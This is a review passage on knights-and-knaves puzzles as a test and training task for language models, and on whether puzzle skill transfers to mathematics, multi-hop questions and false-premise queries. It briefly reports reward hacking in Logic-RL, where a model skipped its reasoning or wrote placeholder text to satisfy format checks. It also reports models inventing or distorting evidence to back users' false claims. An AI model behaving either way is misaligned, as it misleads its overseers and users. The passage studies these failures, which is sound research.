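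To settle the question, researchers would have to look inside the model. They would have to find something in the network that represents a claim as supposed but not believed, change it, and check whether the model's conclusions change too. Probes that separate true statements from false ones wouldn't be enough, because a solver who supposes that Pinky is a knight is reasoning from a false claim.

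## Does skill at these puzzles carry over to other reasoning?

If the puzzles measure an ability to reason from suppositions, models that solve them well should also do better on other tasks that need it. Models can apply what they learn on small puzzles to larger ones, but this is weaker evidence of carryover because the rules stay the same. Stronger evidence would come from puzzles with different rules, other subjects such as mathematics, or everyday questions in which the user assumes something false.

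### Adding a spy

One small change to the rules is to add a third kind of character. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles with knights, knaves and spies, where spies may either lie or tell the truth.

On the ordinary island, the biconditional encoding works in both directions. The speaker's type tells the solver whether the remark S is true, and the truth of S tells the solver the speaker's type. Once there are spies, a remark gives only two one-way rules:

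```
speaker is a knight → S
speaker is a knave  → ¬S
```

If S is true, the solver learns only that the speaker isn't a knave, and if S is false, only that the speaker isn't a knight. The rules would even allow everyone to be a spy, whatever the characters said. The puzzles therefore supplement the characters' remarks with a hint that is always true, such as that there is exactly one spy. *Searching for knights and spies*, a mathematical study from 2014, similarly assumes that knights are in the majority, because otherwise even asking every permitted question might not settle anyone's identity.

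In one of Wu and colleagues' puzzles, exactly one of three players is a spy. Violet says that the number of spies is odd, Uma says that Violet is lying, and Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave. Violet's remark is true, so she isn't a knave. Xavier's remark therefore amounts to "I am a knave." Nobody on the ordinary island can say this, but a spy can, so Xavier is the spy. Uma's remark is false, so she is the knave, and Violet is the knight. A model that had only memorized the rule that nobody says "I am a knave" would conclude that the puzzle has no answer.

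Working alone, the models solved 35 percent of the puzzles with four players, 27 percent with six and 23 percent with eight. This is far better than guessing, since a puzzle with exactly one spy has 32 possible answers for four players and 1,024 for eight. The percentages are averages over small models of widely differing ability, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If the models had been equally good and made independent errors, they would have solved only about 12 percent of the eight-player puzzles. A few models probably did well at every size, while the others solved very few puzzles.

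Wu and colleagues did not give the same models ordinary puzzles without a spy, so it is hard to say how much the spy itself hurt their performance. Some remarks are also unusually complicated. One player says that exactly one of two statements is true: that the number of knaves is even, and that an odd number of the other three players are lying. A fairer test would compare puzzles with and without a spy, keeping the remarks equally complicated.

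### Logic-RL and competition mathematics

The puzzles became a common task for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. *Logic-RL* did much to establish this use, and later work on training methods, including *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* and *SortedRL* (2026), used the same task. Training doesn't always improve performance even on the puzzles themselves. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* that a one-billion-parameter model improved little or not at all with two standard methods.

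*Logic-RL* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on fewer than 5,000 puzzles. The researchers prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model gained 1 point for following this layout and lost 1 for breaking it. It also gained 2 points if it identified every character correctly, lost 1.5 if it got any wrong, and lost 2 if the answer was missing or unreadable. The researchers tightened the layout rules several times because the model got around them, for example by skipping the reasoning or writing "thinking process here" in its place.

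*Logic-RL* tested its puzzle-trained model on problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AIME and the easier AMC. The model's score rose by 125 percent on the AIME and 38 percent on the AMC, although the training included no mathematics. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4 to 9 percent of problems solved would count as 125 percent. The paper concludes that the model had developed "abstract problem-solving schemata" and wasn't just matching patterns from the puzzles.

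Longer answers may also explain some of the gains in mathematics. The average answer grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) during the first 1,000 training steps, and a model that writes out more of its working may do better at mathematics whatever it has learned about logic. *Logic-RL* reports that one model's answers kept getting longer without becoming more accurate, while another model improved as its answers became slightly shorter. Length alone is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, but the two models also differed in their training settings and the difficulty of their puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show how much longer answers contributed to the gains.

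The model may also have learned to format its answers so the scoring program could read them. *Logic-RL* does not control for this, for example by training a copy of the model that is rewarded only for correct formatting.

A third possibility is that the model could already solve the extra problems some of the time. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, point out that a test with one attempt per problem doesn't show whether training made new problems solvable or only made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They make the same objection to *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), which trained a model on several kinds of puzzle, including knights and knaves, and tested it on seven sets of mathematics problems.

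It is also unclear whether the model had learned to handle suppositions properly. In a puzzle that *Logic-RL* prints as an example of the trained model's reasoning, William says that he and Chloe are both knights, Chloe says that Lily is a knight, and Lily says that William is a knave and Jack is a knight. If William is a knight, then so are Chloe and Lily, but Lily calls William a knave, which is a contradiction. The model supposes that William is a knight, notes that it hasn't yet analysed Chloe's statement, and declares a contradiction anyway. It is right to reject the supposition, but it hasn't refuted it, because the contradiction depends on Chloe's statement.

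### Comparing the puzzles with other training

If training on something unrelated improves other reasoning as much as training on these puzzles does, the puzzles' logic probably isn't responsible for the gain. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 knights and knaves puzzles and, in separate runs, on programming problems. The base version had learned mainly to continue text, while the instruct version had also learned to follow instructions. The table gives scores in percent before training and after each kind of training.

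| | Base | After puzzles | After programming | Instruct | After puzzles | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 56 | 68 | 51 | 69 | 73 | 72 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 10 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0 | 31 | 31 | 32 | 18 | 32 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70 | 60 | 80 | 83 | 74 | 84 |

Training on the puzzles raised the base model's MATH500 score by 12 points, while training on programming lowered it, so not just any training would have produced this gain. For the instruct model, training on programming raised the score almost as much as training on the puzzles did.

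The AIME gains are less certain. The 2024 competition has 30 problems, so a gain of ten percentage points is three problems. Li and colleagues report the base model's scores after puzzle training in two tables, which match except that the AIME score is 20 percent in one and 10 percent in the other. If 10 percent is correct, the base model didn't improve on the AIME.

Of the tasks in the table, logic-grid puzzles are the most similar to knights and knaves. The base model improved equally on them after both kinds of training, probably because it had learned to answer in the required form. The instruct model could already do that, and training on knights and knaves lowered its score from 32 to 18 percent. If the training had improved reasoning from suppositions in general, that score should have risen, or at least not fallen.

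Prompt layout affected the instruct model's MATH500 score more than either kind of training did. After training on the puzzles, the model scored 73 percent with the layout used in training, but 3 and 2 percent with two other layouts.

### Better mathematics with fewer suppositions

Maniparambil and colleagues further trained OLMo3-7B, an open model that could already do some mathematics, on four kinds of grid puzzle, none of which involved liars. Instead of relying on single attempts, they allowed 32 tries at each of 100 hard olympiad problems and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right.

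The model solved 16 percent of the problems before training and 23 percent after learning to imitate puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 29 percent. A version that also rewarded unusual correct solutions reached 36 percent.

The researchers also trained a classifier to label the steps in the model's solutions. "Hypothesize" meant making a tentative claim to test it, and "backtrack" meant rejecting a step and going back. Together, these come close to making and discharging a supposition. The original model almost never did either on the mathematics problems. After imitating the puzzle solutions, it averaged 2.0 hypotheses and 0.4 backtracks per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut these figures to 0.6 and 0.08, even though the model solved more problems. Long runs of calculating and checking increased instead.

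Puzzle training can therefore improve a model's mathematics even as the model forms fewer hypotheses. Rewarding unusual solutions moved hypotheses and backtracking closer to their earlier levels, and the score rose by another seven points. This suggests that hypotheses help when a direct approach fails, but the reward could also have helped by encouraging other kinds of variety.

Longer answers could explain part of the first gain, from 16 to 23 percent. After imitating the puzzle solutions, the model wrote about seven times as many labelled steps per mathematics problem. It may also have learned a style of working from the DeepSeek model, which is good at mathematics, so the puzzles may account for only part of the gain.

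### Multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question requires the solver to combine facts from several places, such as the name of someone's friend from one document and the name of the friend's nephew from another. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 10,000 knights and knaves puzzles with two to six characters. They trained other copies on arithmetic problems, invented family trees and questions about fictional people. All four kinds of training improved the models' answers to real multi-hop questions, most of them based on Wikipedia.

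This study controlled for formatting by training further copies of the models with a reward only for putting the answer inside the right tags. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions scored from 0 to 1, this alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.02 to 0.43, so much of that model's improvement after puzzle training may have had nothing to do with reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B hardly changed, going from 0.36 to 0.38, and neither did Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which went from 0.48 to 0.47, so formatting can't explain why these two models improved after training on the puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B fell in between, rising from 0.59 to 0.64 with the formatting reward.

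Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine pieces of knowledge. That fits the results better than the idea that they got better at reasoning from suppositions, because training on the fictional people also helped, and that task requires following chains of facts but no suppositions. The gains were less consistent in two larger models, with four and seven billion parameters. Because of limited memory, the researchers had to train these with less suitable settings, so it isn't clear whether size was the reason.

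### Training on several subjects

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and programming, separately and in succession. Reinforcement learning on logic alone raised the model's score on knights and knaves puzzles, their logic test, from 31 to 38 percent. It also raised scores in mathematics from 82.0 to 83.8, science from 34.9 to 41.0 and programming from 15.0 to 16.1.

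The gains in mathematics and programming are too small to mean much, given margins of error of about 1.5 points for mathematics and 2 for programming. Elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model scores 83.1 in mathematics. The gain in science is larger than the margin of error, but training on mathematics raised the science score even more, to 42.5, and training on programming raised it to 38.7. Part of the improvement could have come from something common to all this training, such as practice in finishing an answer properly. When the model learned by copying logic solutions instead, its mathematics score fell to 78.4.

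If the puzzles drew on a general ability, training in other subjects should also help with them. In Zhu and colleagues' study, training on mathematics, science or programming raised the puzzle score by no more than three points, about the margin of error. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that training on other subjects did little for logic and puzzle tests, and called these skills largely domain-specific. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), the source of Kabra and colleagues' puzzles, reports more transfer in the opposite direction. Training on its logic tasks improved pattern recognition by 13.3 percent and reasoning about graphs (networks of connected points) by 9.1 percent.

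### Planning, proof by contradiction and counterfactuals

None of these studies tests whether the models that do best on the puzzles also do best at planning, proof by contradiction or counterfactual reasoning, the tasks where the ability to reason from suppositions should matter most.

The closest test is CofCA, a set of questions on which Kabra and colleagues' small models also improved. It uses Wikipedia passages rewritten so that a model has to set aside what it knows, as with the sea eel in FOLIO, and answer from the altered text. But the text states the altered facts, so the model doesn't have to work out what else would be different if they were true.

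Comparing scores across many models wouldn't be enough to show whether the skill carries over, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. A better study would also give each model a task of similar length that needs no suppositions, such as the original Web of Lies. It could then test whether puzzle scores predict success at proof by contradiction among models that do equally well on the simpler task.

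A training experiment would test this more directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on puzzles with shortcuts and another on puzzles without them, matching the two sets for length and wording. If skill with suppositions carries over, the second copy should improve more than the first at proof by contradiction, but not at following a chain of facts.

### Questions that assume something false

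In everyday use, a model often encounters false statements that nobody has marked as doubtful. For example, a user might ask for an article about why antibiotics cure flu, and a model that accepts the premise will write a misleading article.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested six models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. Each model answered with reasoning on and with it off or minimal. Another language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, and its judgements closely matched people's on a sample of about 400 responses.

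Reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but they still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims, and 37 to 70 percent when the wording was strongest. Some of the improvement came from greater general scepticism. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B rejected 67 percent of false claims, up from 55, but accepted only 70 percent of true claims, down from 77. The tests date from December 2025 and don't include the strongest current models.

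A model could do badly on these questions and still be excellent at the puzzles, because a puzzle contains everything the solver needs to refute a false supposition. Supposing that antibiotics cure flu leads to a contradiction only if the model has learned that a virus causes flu and that antibiotics don't work on viruses. Sathyanathan and colleagues make the related point that a factual mistake gives a model fewer signs that it should go back than a mistake in mathematics or logic does. Conversely, a model that has learned about antibiotics can reject the claim at once, without supposing anything.

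In the puzzles, the model is also told that some speakers lie, whereas the user's request comes with no such warning and makes agreement seem helpful. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. The models selected or misrepresented facts to fit the claim in 43 percent of these responses and invented evidence in about 12 percent. Practice with knights and knaves wouldn't obviously correct this. Researchers could test whether it does by giving the same questions to a model like the one in *Logic-RL* before and after its training on the puzzles.
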